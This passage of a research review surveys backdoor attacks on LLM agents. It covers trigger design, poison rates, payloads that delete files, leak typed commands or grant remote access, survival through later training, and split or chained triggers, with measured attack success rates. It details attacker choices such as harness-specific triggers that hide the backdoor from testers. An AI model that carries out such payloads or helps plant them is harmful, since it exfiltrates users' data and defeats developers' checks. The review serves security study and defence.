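A matched run rules out only the features that the two runs share, so the model can still react to other odd strings. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the trained trigger could also elicit harmful responses from backdoored models. The model can also learn too narrow a condition. After further clean fine-tuning, one of Zhan and colleagues' models produced the payload in 20% of runs when the trigger appeared at a random point, but in only 2% when it appeared at the earliest possible point. The trained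 model therefore reacts to a condition that only partly overlaps with the attacker's, t ∈ o.

### Recognising the trigger and acting on it

Fine-tuning a backdoor into a model leaves a mark in the weights that is specific to the trigger string. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever a trigger phrase preceded the question. Khilar then compared each model's weights with those of its base model and ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the change in weights acted on it, relative to several clean fine-tunes. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top token was part of the trigger. But resetting all the examined weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%, so the backdoor doesn't depend on the mark.

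Other research suggests that recognising a trigger and responding to it are partly separate. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies triggers that make a model switch languages, and finds that the model represents them in the first 7.5% to 25% of its layers. Some of the components that process these triggers also handle the language the model switches to, so the backdoor reuses components the model already has. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), many internal features responded reliably to a trigger, but switching them off rarely prevented the change of language. Different features, in the information passed from layer to layer, could suppress it.

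The same split appears in tool-calling agents. Huang and colleagues planted backdoors whose poisoned runs contained a fixed phrase acknowledging the trigger. They then trained three of the models to acknowledge the trigger, decline the malicious action and continue the user's task. All three still wrote the phrase whenever the trigger was present, but they almost never carried out the malicious action.

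### Kerkoporta

*Kerkoporta* tests these ideas on coding agents that reason before they act. Syros and colleagues had a large teacher model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, solve coding tasks in Claude Code and kept about 2,400 correct runs. They trained two smaller models from the same family on these runs, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which people can run on their own computers. The trigger appeared only in tool results. Each model learned one of three payloads: deleting the agent's working files, leaking the commands the user types from then on, or giving the attacker remote access to the machine.

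Deleting the files ends the task because nothing remains to work on. With the other two payloads, the agent makes the malicious tool call alongside the harmless one, completes the user's task, and reports only that task.

There were two kinds of test. The familiar tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks, although the model had not trained on them. The unfamiliar ones used five well-known open-source repositories, with the trigger in a file's name or contents and an innocent request such as summarising the documentation. The attack success rates were:

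| Model and harm | Familiar tasks, 25% poison | Unfamiliar repositories, 25% poison | Familiar tasks, 50% poison | Unfamiliar repositories, 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, deleted files | 95.3% | 63.4% | 95.3% | 84.4% |
| 4B, leaked commands | 92.2% | 32.7% | 85.9% | 94.8% |
| 4B, remote access | 85.9% | 44.3% | 93.7% | 89.7% |
| 9B, deleted files | 100% | 49.2% | 100% | 94.0% |
| 9B, leaked commands | 95.3% | 58.4% | 93.8% | 84.1% |
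| 9B, remote access | 96.9% | 57.9% | 95.3% | 89.0% |

At the lower poison rate, testing only on familiar tasks would have greatly overstated how well the backdoor works on unfamiliar repositories. Raising the poison rate closed most of the gap between the two, and model size made no consistent difference. The 4B model that leaks commands did better on the unfamiliar repositories than on familiar tasks, perhaps because the repository requests are short and simple.

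The averages for unfamiliar repositories combine very different results. With 25% poison, the 4B model never carried out any of the payloads when asked to report a package's version, but it did so in 90% to 95% of runs when asked to find and implement marked comments. Whether the string triggered the learned action therefore depended on the situation. The percentages exclude runs in which the agent never encountered the trigger, up to 10 of every 100.

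The payload rarely appeared without the trigger. Syros and colleagues made 1,200 runs without it, 100 for each of twelve combinations of model, harm and poison rate, and the payload appeared in five. All five were on a single repository and involved the 9B model with the remote-access payload at 50% poison. However, a model with no misfires in 100 runs could still have a true misfire rate of up to about 3%.

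#### The reasoning that mentions the trigger

In the poisoned runs, the model's reasoning acknowledges the trigger just before the payload and notes afterwards that it has carried the payload out. To see whether this mattered, Syros and colleagues removed these passages and retrained the models that leak commands, with the poison rate still at 50%:

| Model | Test | With the acknowledgement | Without it |
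|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Familiar tasks | 85.9% | 1.6% |
| 4B | Unfamiliar repositories | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| 9B | Familiar tasks | 93.8% | 60.9% |
| 9B | Unfamiliar repositories | 84.1% | 0.0% |

Syros and colleagues don't establish why the effect is so large, but loss masking offers a plausible explanation. The acknowledgement is text the model writes, so it counts towards the loss, and it gives the model a stepping stone between a few characters in a long tool result and an unusual command:

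P(payload | page) ≈ P(acknowledgement | page) × P(payload | acknowledgement, page)

The model can learn each factor more easily than a direct link from trigger to payload. Once it has written the acknowledgement, that plain sentence in its context cues the payload, whatever the repository looks like. This also fits the separation Huang and colleagues observed between recognising and acting.

The 9B model's 60.9% is the most informative number in the table. Without the acknowledgement, the model still learned a link to the payload, but that link relied on features of the training tasks and failed completely outside them. A backdoor that seems to work without explicit reasoning may therefore succeed largely because the test tasks resemble the training tasks. Boisvert and colleagues describe their poisoned web examples as simply swapping one action for another. Their attack succeeded almost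 every time, but they tested it on the same set of sites that the training data came from.

A trained backdoor is not always visible in the model's reasoning. Both models were small, and Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked entirely harmless.

#### Other harnesses

Someone who publishes a model can't choose the software its users will run it in. Syros and colleagues built their poisoned runs in Claude Code and then tried the models in two other coding harnesses without adapting them:

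| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 97.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% |
| 9B | 91.0% | 77.0% | 63.0% |

Pi's tool for running commands closely resembles the one in Claude Code. Codex's tool has a different name and expects its input in another form, so the model has to write the payload in a format it wasn't trained on. The models failed mainly by not starting the payload, since they reproduced it almost perfectly when they did produce it.

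Syros and colleagues also tied the backdoor to a single harness. They trained the model to produce the payload only when a tool result contained the trigger and the harness gave the model a certain tool. (Triggers split across several observations extend this idea.) The training data included clean runs with only the trigger and clean runs with only the tool. With both present, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of runs for the 4B model and 95.0% for the 9B model. It never succeeded without the tool or in Pi.

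This is the clearest sign in *Kerkoporta* that a model can learn a precise condition from contrasting examples, although here too no version was trained without them. The 9B model still produced the payload in 1% to 5% of runs without the trigger. The zeros are more worrying for anyone checking a downloaded model, because a tester who knew the exact trigger but ran the model in the wrong harness would have found nothing.

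### Why later reinforcement learning leaves the backdoor in place

Implanting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary coding. To repair the damage, Syros and colleagues added a short phase of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and a program scores the results. The middle columns show average scores on two coding benchmarks:

| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
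|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4B, backdoored | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B, after 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9B, backdoored | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B, after 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

Syros and colleagues' claim that this phase recovers most or all of the lost ability holds for the 4B model. The 9B model hardly improved unless one excludes the runs that exceeded the time limit, which had become much more common because the fine-tuned model reasons at greater length. It is also unclear whether the poison caused the initial loss of five to seven points, since they cite research in which fine-tuning similar models on clean data lowered scores by about five points.

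The backdoor survived in both models, and the way this kind of training works explains why. The method, called GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and gives every attempt an advantage A, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Leaving aside a limit on the size of each update, the weights then move in the direction

Σ A × ∇ log π(action | history)

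summed over all the actions in all the attempts. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in weights that would make an action more probable. If the trigger never appears in any history, no term in the sum concerns what the model does after seeing it. The training could still weaken the backdoor indirectly, because the same weights serve many purposes, but nothing pushes it to.

Even if a trigger did appear during training, the backdoor might survive, because, as Boisvert and colleagues point out, a reward based only on the outcome doesn't penalise a payload that leaves the task intact. They trained a backdoored customer-service agent with the same method on 200 tasks that didn't contain the trigger. Its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to about 45%, while the attack success rate stayed between 99.6% and 99.7%.

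Twelve or 22 training steps would be a weak test on their own, especially since the attacker ran them. Zhan and colleagues first fine-tuned their agents on clean runs, as an unsuspecting developer might, and then gave them 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 20% for a model with 7 billion weights and to 7% for one with 30 billion. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 20% and 8%. The larger model would have hidden the backdoor poorly anyway, because implanting it had cut the model's success on ordinary tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%.

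Fine-tuning on clean data doesn't always remove a backdoor. In Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, the attack success rate stayed above 90% after training on thousands of clean examples. The studies used different tasks, data and amounts of training, so it is uncertain why their results differ.

Training does reliably remove the payload when the trigger is present and the recorded response is harmless. Huang and colleagues did this with backdoors they had planted themselves, eliminating the payload in 37 of 40 cases and leaving 1% to 2% in the other three. Such runs supply the terms missing from the sum above, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't write these runs.

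### What the poison rates mean

The high poison rates in *Kerkoporta*, like those of Wang and colleagues, suit an attacker who trains the model privately and then publishes it. Syros and colleagues give the rates relative to the number of clean runs and pair every poisoned run with a clean counterfactual, so the poisoned share of the final mixture is smaller than the stated rate. For every 100 clean runs, a rate of 50% adds 50 poisoned runs and 50 counterfactuals, which makes a quarter of the mixture poisoned. At a rate of 25%, the poisoned share is a sixth.

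Someone who slips a few runs into another party's dataset can still write the reasoning in the poisoned runs and include matching runs without the trigger. But the developer decides how many other runs go into the mixture, which tokens count towards the loss and what training follows.

Syros and colleagues tested no poison rate below 25% in *Kerkoporta*, so the high rates they used shouldn't reassure anyone who accepts data from strangers. At 25%, the attack already succeeded in at least 85.9% of runs on familiar tasks. Boisvert and colleagues, whose attacker only supplies data, reached nearly 100% success with a poison rate of 5% in a customer-service setting where the training and test tasks came from the same simulated shop. An attacker who knows which site or tool an agent will work with may not need the backdoor to generalise beyond it.

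## Which strings work as triggers and who can make them appear

An attacker has to choose the trigger before training, usually without knowing who will run the agent. Some triggers require the attacker to edit a page later. Others appear without further work, but the backdoor then activates for people the attacker never meant to target.

### Rare or ordinary, planted or natural

Whether a trigger string is rare or ordinary is easy to confuse with how it reaches the agent. A rare string might be a made-up code word, while an ordinary one might be a brand name or a sentence about privacy. Either kind can be planted by the attacker or appear without the attacker's involvement.

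| String | How it gets there | Who decides when the backdoor fires | Accidental firing | What a reader of the page notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Planted | The attacker, by editing something the agent reads | Almost never | An odd string, unless the attacker hides it |
| Rare | Natural | Whoever sends the agent to the place where the string already is | Seldom, and only at that place | Very little, because the string belongs there |
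| Ordinary | Planted | The attacker, but also anyone who happens to write the same words | As often as the words occur elsewhere | Usually nothing |
| Ordinary | Natural | Users and their surroundings | Whenever the words turn up, since nobody aims them | Nothing |

Syros and colleagues planted a rare code word in repository files. Qiu and colleagues instead looked for rare strings that occur naturally. They explored an online shop along the route to a harmful purchase and picked out tokens found only on the pages of that route. Nobody has to edit the shop, because the later parts of their trigger are already in it.

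In their customer-service tests, Boisvert and colleagues planted ordinary text in a customer's record, a passage that reads like a privacy notice. Yang and colleagues used a brand name, which is also ordinary text but doesn't need to be planted. They point out that only the attacker knows a conventional trigger, whereas ordinary users can set off the backdoor without realising it when the trigger is a common phrase.

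A date is an extreme case of a natural trigger. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) trained agents to leak the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. The backdoor fired on at least 99.6% of requests with that year and on at most 0.6% of requests with an earlier one. The harness supplies the date, so this is not strictly an observation trigger, but it shows what an attacker gives up by not planting the trigger. When the year arrives, every copy of the model starts leaking at once, and the attacker can't choose the victims or stop the leaks.

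The same words can be natural on one occasion and planted on the next. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, used specialist words as query triggers, for example words that people who stream video would type anyway. After the backdoor fires, the agent contacts the attacker's server, which can return text containing the same words. The agent may repeat them in its answer, and they can then reactivate the backdoor on a later turn when the user's message contains none of them. (Zhang and Pei's estimates for long conversations assume that the trigger stays active in this way.)

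The false-trigger rate doesn't capture accidental firing by a natural trigger, because it covers only runs without the trigger. Let b be the share of ordinary runs in which the string turns up by chance, s the attack success rate and f the false-trigger rate. The share of ordinary runs with the payload is then

b × s + (1 − b) × f

Suppose an agent reads 20 unrelated pages per run, with s = 90% and f = 0.1%. If the trigger is a string found on one page in 10,000, it turns up in 0.2% of runs, and the payload appears in about 0.28%. If the trigger is a brand name found on one page in 50, it turns up in 33% of runs, and the payload appears in about 30%. Models backdoored with either trigger would look equally well behaved in a test on pages without it.

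A rare trigger is only useful if it can still appear when the attacker needs it. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), which studies triggers in a model's own answers, compares candidate words by their frequency in collections of ordinary chats. A rare English word for the smell of rain had a frequency of 0.000079 in one collection and zero in another. It would hardly ever fire by accident, but it was very hard to get the model to say it without suspicious phrasing. The paper instead uses a word that suits several unrelated subjects. An attacker who can write on a web page doesn't have this problem, because they can type the rare word themselves.

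### How little poison is enough

Boisvert and colleagues looked for the least poisoned data needed to implant an observation trigger when the attacker supplies some of the training runs.

One setting was τ-Bench, a simulated shop whose customer-service agent looks up records and changes orders by calling tools. A large model attempted 500 training tasks ten times each, and the researchers kept 4,000 successful runs. In the poisoned runs, the trigger is in a tool's reply, and the agent's next action sends the customer's data to a remote server. The other setting was WebArena, with about 45,000 pairs of a web page and an action. In the poisoned pairs, the trigger is in a hidden page element, and the action sends the user's goal to the attacker. The tests used 115 customer-service tasks and 165 web tasks from outside the training data.

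| Setting | Poisoned samples | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Customer service | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| Customer service | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| Web | about 225 | 0.5% | Lowest number with any effect |
| Web | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

In customer service, 20 additional poisoned samples turned a backdoor that hardly ever worked into one that almost always did. A filter that removed a fifth of the 100 poisoned runs might therefore have stopped the attack, although an attacker who expected a filter could supply 200. The exact threshold is also uncertain. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same mixture, near the threshold in their own experiments, and varied only the random seed. Attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%, although the training losses differed by no more than 0.007.

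A poison rate that works in one setting may not work in another. A rate of 2% had almost no effect in customer service, while 1% was more than enough on the web. The numbers of poisoned samples aren't directly comparable either, partly because a customer-service sample is a whole run and a web sample is one page with one action.

Pallakonda and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the training data. In 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently and counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000. Adding clean data didn't prevent installation, but it did make the backdoor less likely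 to fire without its trigger. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models fired on no more than 2% of untriggered requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did.

Their threshold of 750 is far above the 100 runs that were enough in customer service. This could be because their trigger changes only the year in a system message and the clean examples contain other years, so the model has to learn a fine distinction. The training method could also explain the gap, since they trained a small set of added weights, while Boisvert and colleagues trained the whole model. Neither number is a safe limit for developers.

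#### Model size and a second kind of shop

Boisvert and colleagues also tried four sizes of the same model family in customer service, with 200 poisoned runs each (a poison rate of 5%):

| Weights in the model | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 47.0% | 33.0% |
| 7 billion | 99.7% | 35.4% |
| 14 billion | 99.7% | 41.3% |
| 32 billion | 99.7% | 52.3% |

Larger models were no safer, and the smallest was the hardest to backdoor, needing a poison rate of 25% for the attack to succeed 99.7% of the time. Boisvert and colleagues say the poisoned models perform ordinary tasks as well as clean ones, which slightly overstates the result for the 7-billion-parameter model. The clean version completed 41.7% of tasks, six points more than the poisoned one, though that difference could just barely be due to chance.

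They then gave the retail agents airline tasks. At the same 5% poison rate, the trigger worked in 82.1% of runs for the 7-billion-parameter model but only 1.0% for the 3-billion-parameter one. Raising the poison rate to 50% increased these figures to 98.1% and 54.6%. The smaller model had apparently learned to react to the trigger as part of a retail conversation, much like the models in *Kerkoporta* whose backdoors worked on familiar coding tasks but failed on unfamiliar ones. An attacker therefore can't assume that a trigger that works on the training site will also work on another site.

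#### A payload that leaves the task

The payload also affects the agents' performance. In another web experiment with a 5% poison rate, Boisvert and colleagues had the triggered agent navigate to the attacker's website instead of leaking the user's goal. The attack succeeded in 69% of runs, and the agents completed only 5% of their tasks, compared with 14% to 16% for agents with the data-leaking payload at the same poison rate.

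The explanation given is that redirection takes the agent away from its task, whereas the agent can leak information and still complete the task. This explains the low task completion well. It may also explain why the attack is weaker, since going to an unrelated site conflicts with nearly everything else the agent has learned to do on a page. Redirection would still be useful to a seller whose listing the agent is reading, though the user would probably notice that the shoes never arrived.

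### Natural language and random codes

Boisvert and colleagues compared triggers that differed in wording and length, keeping the web setting otherwise unchanged. The natural-language trigger was a passage about website accessibility, and the random one was a list of invented request and session codes.

| Trigger | Length in tokens | Success at 5% poison | Success at 25% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
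| Natural language | 100 | 98.2% | About 100% |
| Natural language | 500 | 90.9% | About 100% |
| Random codes | 100 | 8.4% | 59.0% |
| Random codes | 500 | 0.6% | 67.9% |

The trigger's wording mattered much more than its length, which had little consistent effect. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that models need more examples to learn random triggers because these lack linguistic patterns. With the 100-token random trigger, raising the poison rate to 25% to force the association also cut ordinary task completion from 21.6% to 11.4%.

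This seems to conflict with the success of short made-up code words elsewhere. Syros and colleagues' models reacted to one in tool results, though with much heavier poisoning. The surrounding text may explain the difference. A page in the form of an accessibility tree is full of element numbers, web addresses and identifiers, so another list of codes may hardly stand out, while several sentences of essay prose stand out in the middle of a shop's order page. If so, the natural-language trigger worked well because it was unusual for its location, and it might do worse on a page of articles about web design, but nobody has tested this.

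Although the passage is in natural language and its words may all be familiar, a particular sequence of 100 tokens almost never recurs by chance. If the model has learned the exact passage, the backdoor should very rarely fire by accident. If it has learned something looser, such as any long statement about accessibility, then the real accessibility statements on many websites could set it off. Showing the agent pages with other passages on the same subject would help distinguish the two cases.

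### Triggers taught during pretraining

Hu and colleagues tested a rare trigger and an ordinary one, assuming a different attacker who can only put documents on the public web and hope they end up in a pretraining corpus. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, with 0.1% of the training text poisoned in the main experiments. Each model then went through clean post-training: supervised fine-tuning, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The payload downloads a script that the attacker can replace at any time, so the harm can change after training ends.

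The rare trigger is a short row of an unusual punctuation mark. The ordinary trigger is any file path that contains the name of a certain AI company, and such paths would come up in everyday work on that company's machines. Hu and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter model with 982 paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents, and it produced the payload in 50.9% of attempts, compared with 50.0% for paths taken from the documents. The model had therefore learned the general pattern rather than specific paths.

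#### What 92.7% means

The headline figure is higher because it counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the payload. Suppose the payload has a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt, independently of the others. The chance that it never appears in 32 attempts is 0.99³² ≈ 72.5%, so the prompt counts as a success 27.5% of the time.

After all post-training, the results were as follows, averaged over three training runs:

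| Model size | Ordinary path, any of 32 | Ordinary path, single try | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

With the largest model, an ordinary path thus triggered the backdoor about half the time on a single try, which is alarming even without the 32 attempts. The rare string worked about once in 55 tries. Results varied a lot between training runs: for the 4-billion-parameter model, single-try rates ranged from 37.2% to 61.8% with ordinary paths and from 0.2% to 4.0% with the rare string.

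The rare string's successes were concentrated in a small group of prompts. If its 1.8% chance of producing the payload had applied equally to every prompt, around 44% of prompts would have produced it at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. On those prompts, the payload appeared in roughly 17% of attempts. Repeated encounters with the trigger therefore help the attacker much more when the situations vary than when the agent keeps meeting the trigger in the same unpromising situation.

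#### Neither trigger was on a web page

The ordinary paths were in the user's own request, so they are query triggers as defined earlier. The rare string was in a short block of context appended to the request, such as a chat message, a ticket excerpt or a few lines of a log. This context imitates injected text, but the agent didn't fetch it with a tool, and the evaluation checked only the model's first response. So neither the 92.7% nor the 10.5% figure measures how well a trigger works on a live web page.

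The rare string's weak results don't seem to be due to its placement in the context block. When Hu and colleagues inserted it at a random point in the request instead, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 12.5% over 32 attempts and 2.7% on a single attempt.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the two triggers came with different requests. The researchers put the ordinary paths in requests to set up software. One of these asks for a remote setup script, and a command that downloads and runs a script is a natural answer to it. For the rare string, they used tasks such as searching files or checking logs and deliberately excluded downloads and installations. So part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from how well the payload suits the request.

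The setup requests can't fully explain the effect, because models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command. The poisoned models were not tested on similar setup requests with a different company's name in the path. The trigger-free tests used general command-line prompts and the rare-string tasks with the string removed, so they can't show how much of the effect depends on the company's name and how much on being asked to set something up.

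Hu and colleagues call the ordinary trigger the more dangerous of the two. A good argument for this, independent of the numbers, is that the victim's own machine supplies the trigger, and a filter can't remove ordinary file paths without breaking the user's work. But the attack depends on the right machine running a model trained on the poisoned data. The rare string is still more practical, even at 1.8%, for someone who controls a web page and wants to reach whichever agents visit it.

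#### How the documents taught the rule

The wording of the poisoned documents mattered more than the choice of trigger. The results so far come from documents that state the rule as a fact, for example in a commit message (a programmer's note on a code change). A second design uses transcripts in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. With these transcripts, the 4-billion-parameter model scored only 3.2% over 32 attempts on ordinary paths and 0.0% on the rare string.

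Hu and colleagues tentatively suggest that clean post-training overwrites a pattern of replies more easily than a piece of supposed knowledge. The development of the backdoor fits this explanation. Straight after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model responded to ordinary paths on an average of 30.2% of prompts over 32 attempts, with individual training runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. After clean supervised fine-tuning, the average rose to 92.0%. The base model hadn't yet learned the chat format, and fine-tuning taught it how to act on what it had already absorbed. A developer who tested only the base model could have concluded that the poison had failed.

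Smaller amounts of poison gave weak and erratic results. With the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model responded to 0.8% of prompts over 32 attempts after training on 50,000 poisoned documents (0.01% of the corpus), and to 1.4% after training on 2,500. The single-attempt rates were 0.04% and 0.07%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a smaller corpus with 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8%, five times the average for that size in the main experiment, although its poison rate was a quarter as high. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and results varied a lot between runs in the main experiment. With 250 poisoned documents, no model had a measurable backdoor after post-training.

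### Why these results don't rank the triggers

At first sight the two comparisons agree. Ordinary language beat random codes by 98.2% to 8.4% in Boisvert and colleagues' experiment, and ordinary paths beat the rare string by 92.7% to 10.5% in Hu and colleagues'. But the triggers have little in common:

| | Fine-tuning on web tasks | Pretraining on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trigger | One fixed passage of 100 tokens | Any path with a certain name in it |
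| Rare trigger | 100 tokens of invented codes | A short row of one punctuation mark |
| Place of the trigger | Hidden element on a page | User's request, or context appended to it |
| Payload | Leak the user's goal | Download and run a script |
| What counts as a success | The payload appears in a run | The payload appears in any of 32 attempts |

Results from other studies don't give a simple ranking of triggers either. Syros and colleagues' code word, a rare string in a tool's output, succeeded in 84.1% to 94.8% of runs on unfamiliar repositories at their higher poison rate. Yang and colleagues' ordinary brand name in search results reached 78%, part of which was normal shopping. The poison rates, models and payloads all differ, so this comparison doesn't show that rare strings work better in observations, nor do the pretraining results show that rare strings are weak.

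Triggers can also be ranked in more than one way. A string that a model learns easily may not survive later training, and one that survives may fire too often to stay secret. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) measures how well a backdoor passes from a teacher model to a student trained on the teacher's answers. Triggers made of tokens that occur more often in the training text carried over better. This is plausible because a student is unlikely to learn a reaction to a string it never sees in training. Common tokens make good triggers by this measure, but they are also more likely to fire by accident.

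A fair comparison of trigger strings would change only the string and keep the payload, the tasks, the trigger's location and the number of poisoned samples the same. It would report success on a single try and how often the string appears in pages where nobody planted it. For the attack covered here, the string would also have to arrive through a real tool call.

Attackers can reduce accidental firing without giving up ordinary words by requiring several of them at once. Zhang and Pei trained agents to react only when the user's query contained every word in a set of one to five:

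| Words required | Payload when all are present | Payload on general queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% |

The ranges cover three models and, in the middle column, three subject areas. Surprisingly, the stricter condition was also slightly more reliable. However, the last column comes from 5,000 general-purpose queries, most of which would contain none of the specialist words. Someone working in the field could easily write a query with all but one of the required words.

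## Triggers split across several observations

In Zhang and Pei's experiment, all the required words had to be in one query. An attacker can also split a trigger across several pages, files or tool replies, so that no single text contains all of it. The backdoor then works as a logical AND, and the payload should follow only when the agent has read every part. This can work because old observations stay in the model's input, at least until the harness shortens the history.

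### Any order, a fixed order or a chain

Suppose one part of a trigger is in the description of a pair of sneakers and another is in the shop's size guide. The attacker can choose between three rules for combining them:

| Form | Condition | In the sneaker run |
|---|---|---|
| Any order | Each part occurs in some observation so far | The agent reads both pages, whichever comes first |
| Fixed order | t₁ occurs before t₂, t₂ before t₃, and so on | The agent reads the description first and the size guide later |
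| Chain | Fixed order, and each malicious action brings up the page with the next part | The string in the description makes the agent open a size guide it doesn't need, and the string there makes it send away the user's address |

Under the any-order and fixed-order rules, the agent does nothing unusual until it has read every part of the trigger. In a chain, it misbehaves from the first part on, which gives an observer more chances to notice, but the attacker doesn't have to rely on the agent visiting the later pages by chance.

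In a fixed-order trigger, other text can come between the parts. *Silent Sabotage* (2026) applies the same rule to robots, with a sequence of the robot's own actions as the trigger, but it puts the rule in the system prompt instead of training it into the model.

*Collaborative Shadows* (2025) splits the payload rather than the trigger, spreading the pieces of an attack among the tools of a multi-agent system whose models are unmodified. A single trigger whose effects pass from one step to the next, as in the workflows that Feng and colleagues describe, isn't a split trigger either, because the agent needs to encounter only one string.

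### Teaching a model to wait for the other parts

Researchers first spread triggers over several turns in chat models, where every part comes from the user. Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, used topics instead of fixed strings as triggers. They trained Vicuna-7B to answer a harmful question about one topic only if another topic had come up earlier in the conversation. When both topics came up, the model answered in 94% and 93% of conversations in two versions of the experiment, compared with 12% and 3% for a model trained only on clean conversations. When only one of the topics came up, the backdoored model refused 96% of harmful questions.

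Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, tested whether such a model learns to require both parts of the trigger. They trained models to refuse harmless questions when a conversation contained both parts and to answer normally when it contained only one. Mistral-7B refused in 79% to nearly 100% of conversations with both parts, depending on the trigger type and poison rate, and in at most 11% of conversations with one part. Llama 3 8B learned the condition much less well. In its worst configuration, it refused in 60% of conversations with only one part and also refused about 14% of requests with neither.

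The researchers then changed how the two parts appeared to Mistral:

- **Swapped order.** When the parts were names or strings found by an optimiser, swapping them changed the success rate by little more than one percentage point. With rare words, it fell by 11 to 29 points. Tong and colleagues call the learned condition independent of position, which is too strong for the rare words.
- **A longer gap.** Moving the second part one turn later reduced success to between 12% and 76%.
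- **The same part twice.** With names, repeating one part almost never set off the refusal. With nonsense strings, it did so in up to 76% of conversations, so some of these models had learned to react to any two odd strings.

The drop with a longer gap matters most for agents. An agent may read much more text between two parts of a trigger than one additional chat turn, and the harness may have removed the earlier part before the agent reads the later one.

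Examples with incomplete triggers are essential for this kind of training. When such examples were too scarce, a model in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* reacted to an incomplete trigger every time. The problem is worse if one part of the trigger is easier to recognise than another. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) combined a fixed string with a minimum input length, and its training data covered all four combinations of the two conditions. The string could still outweigh the weaker length signal, so the researchers sampled their training examples with particular attention to the length limit.

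Splitting a trigger into more parts gives the attacker more incomplete combinations to rule out. If the order doesn't matter, n parts have 2ⁿ − 2 nonempty incomplete combinations, which is 2 for two parts, 6 for three and 30 for five. If the order matters, the attacker also has to rule out wrong sequences, which brings the total to 14 for three parts and 324 for five. *Composite Backdoor Attacks* warns that dividing a prompt into too many components makes it hard to prevent every false activation.

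### Chain-of-Trigger

Qiu and colleagues built a three-part trigger chain for shopping agents. Their attacker trains an agent for a particular job, controls all of its training data and offers the agent to others. In WebShop, the attacker wants the agent to buy the most expensive item. The chain consists of a rare string in the user's request and two strings that already appear on the shop's own pages along the route to that item.

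Let S be the set of parts that the agent has already met and acted on. The agent should take its k-th malicious action when

tₖ is in the newest text and S = {t₁, …, tₖ₋₁}

The newest text is the request when k = 1 and the latest observation for larger k. A part enters S only once all the earlier parts are in it, so the condition enforces their order even though S is an unordered set. In a shop, the malicious actions would naturally be running a search that brings up the expensive item, clicking on it and buying it.

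If the agent has encountered part of the trigger but the condition doesn't hold for any k, it should step back, which means breaking off the malicious sequence. If it hasn't encountered any part, it should do what the user asked.

#### Why the agent has to learn to step back

Qiu and colleagues chose the later strings so that each one appears where the previous malicious action leads. Seeing t₃ is therefore good evidence that t₁ and t₂ came before it, so a model could learn the shortcut of reacting to t₃ alone and still score perfectly on complete chains.

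Two kinds of training examples counter this. In an interrupted chain, the agent has followed every part up to tₖ₋₁, but the next page lacks tₖ. In an out-of-order chain, the page contains tₖ, but an earlier part is missing. In both cases, the recorded next action is to step back. Qiu and colleagues mixed these with examples of complete chains and a larger number of clean shopping steps.

They then tested each step on 393 trajectories:

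| Model | Success at step 1 | Success at step 2 | Success at step 3 | Highest false-trigger rate on a partial chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| AgentEvol-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 98% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 95% | 100% | 0% |

These are success rates for individual steps. If errors at different steps are independent, Llama would complete the whole chain in 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 92% of runs.

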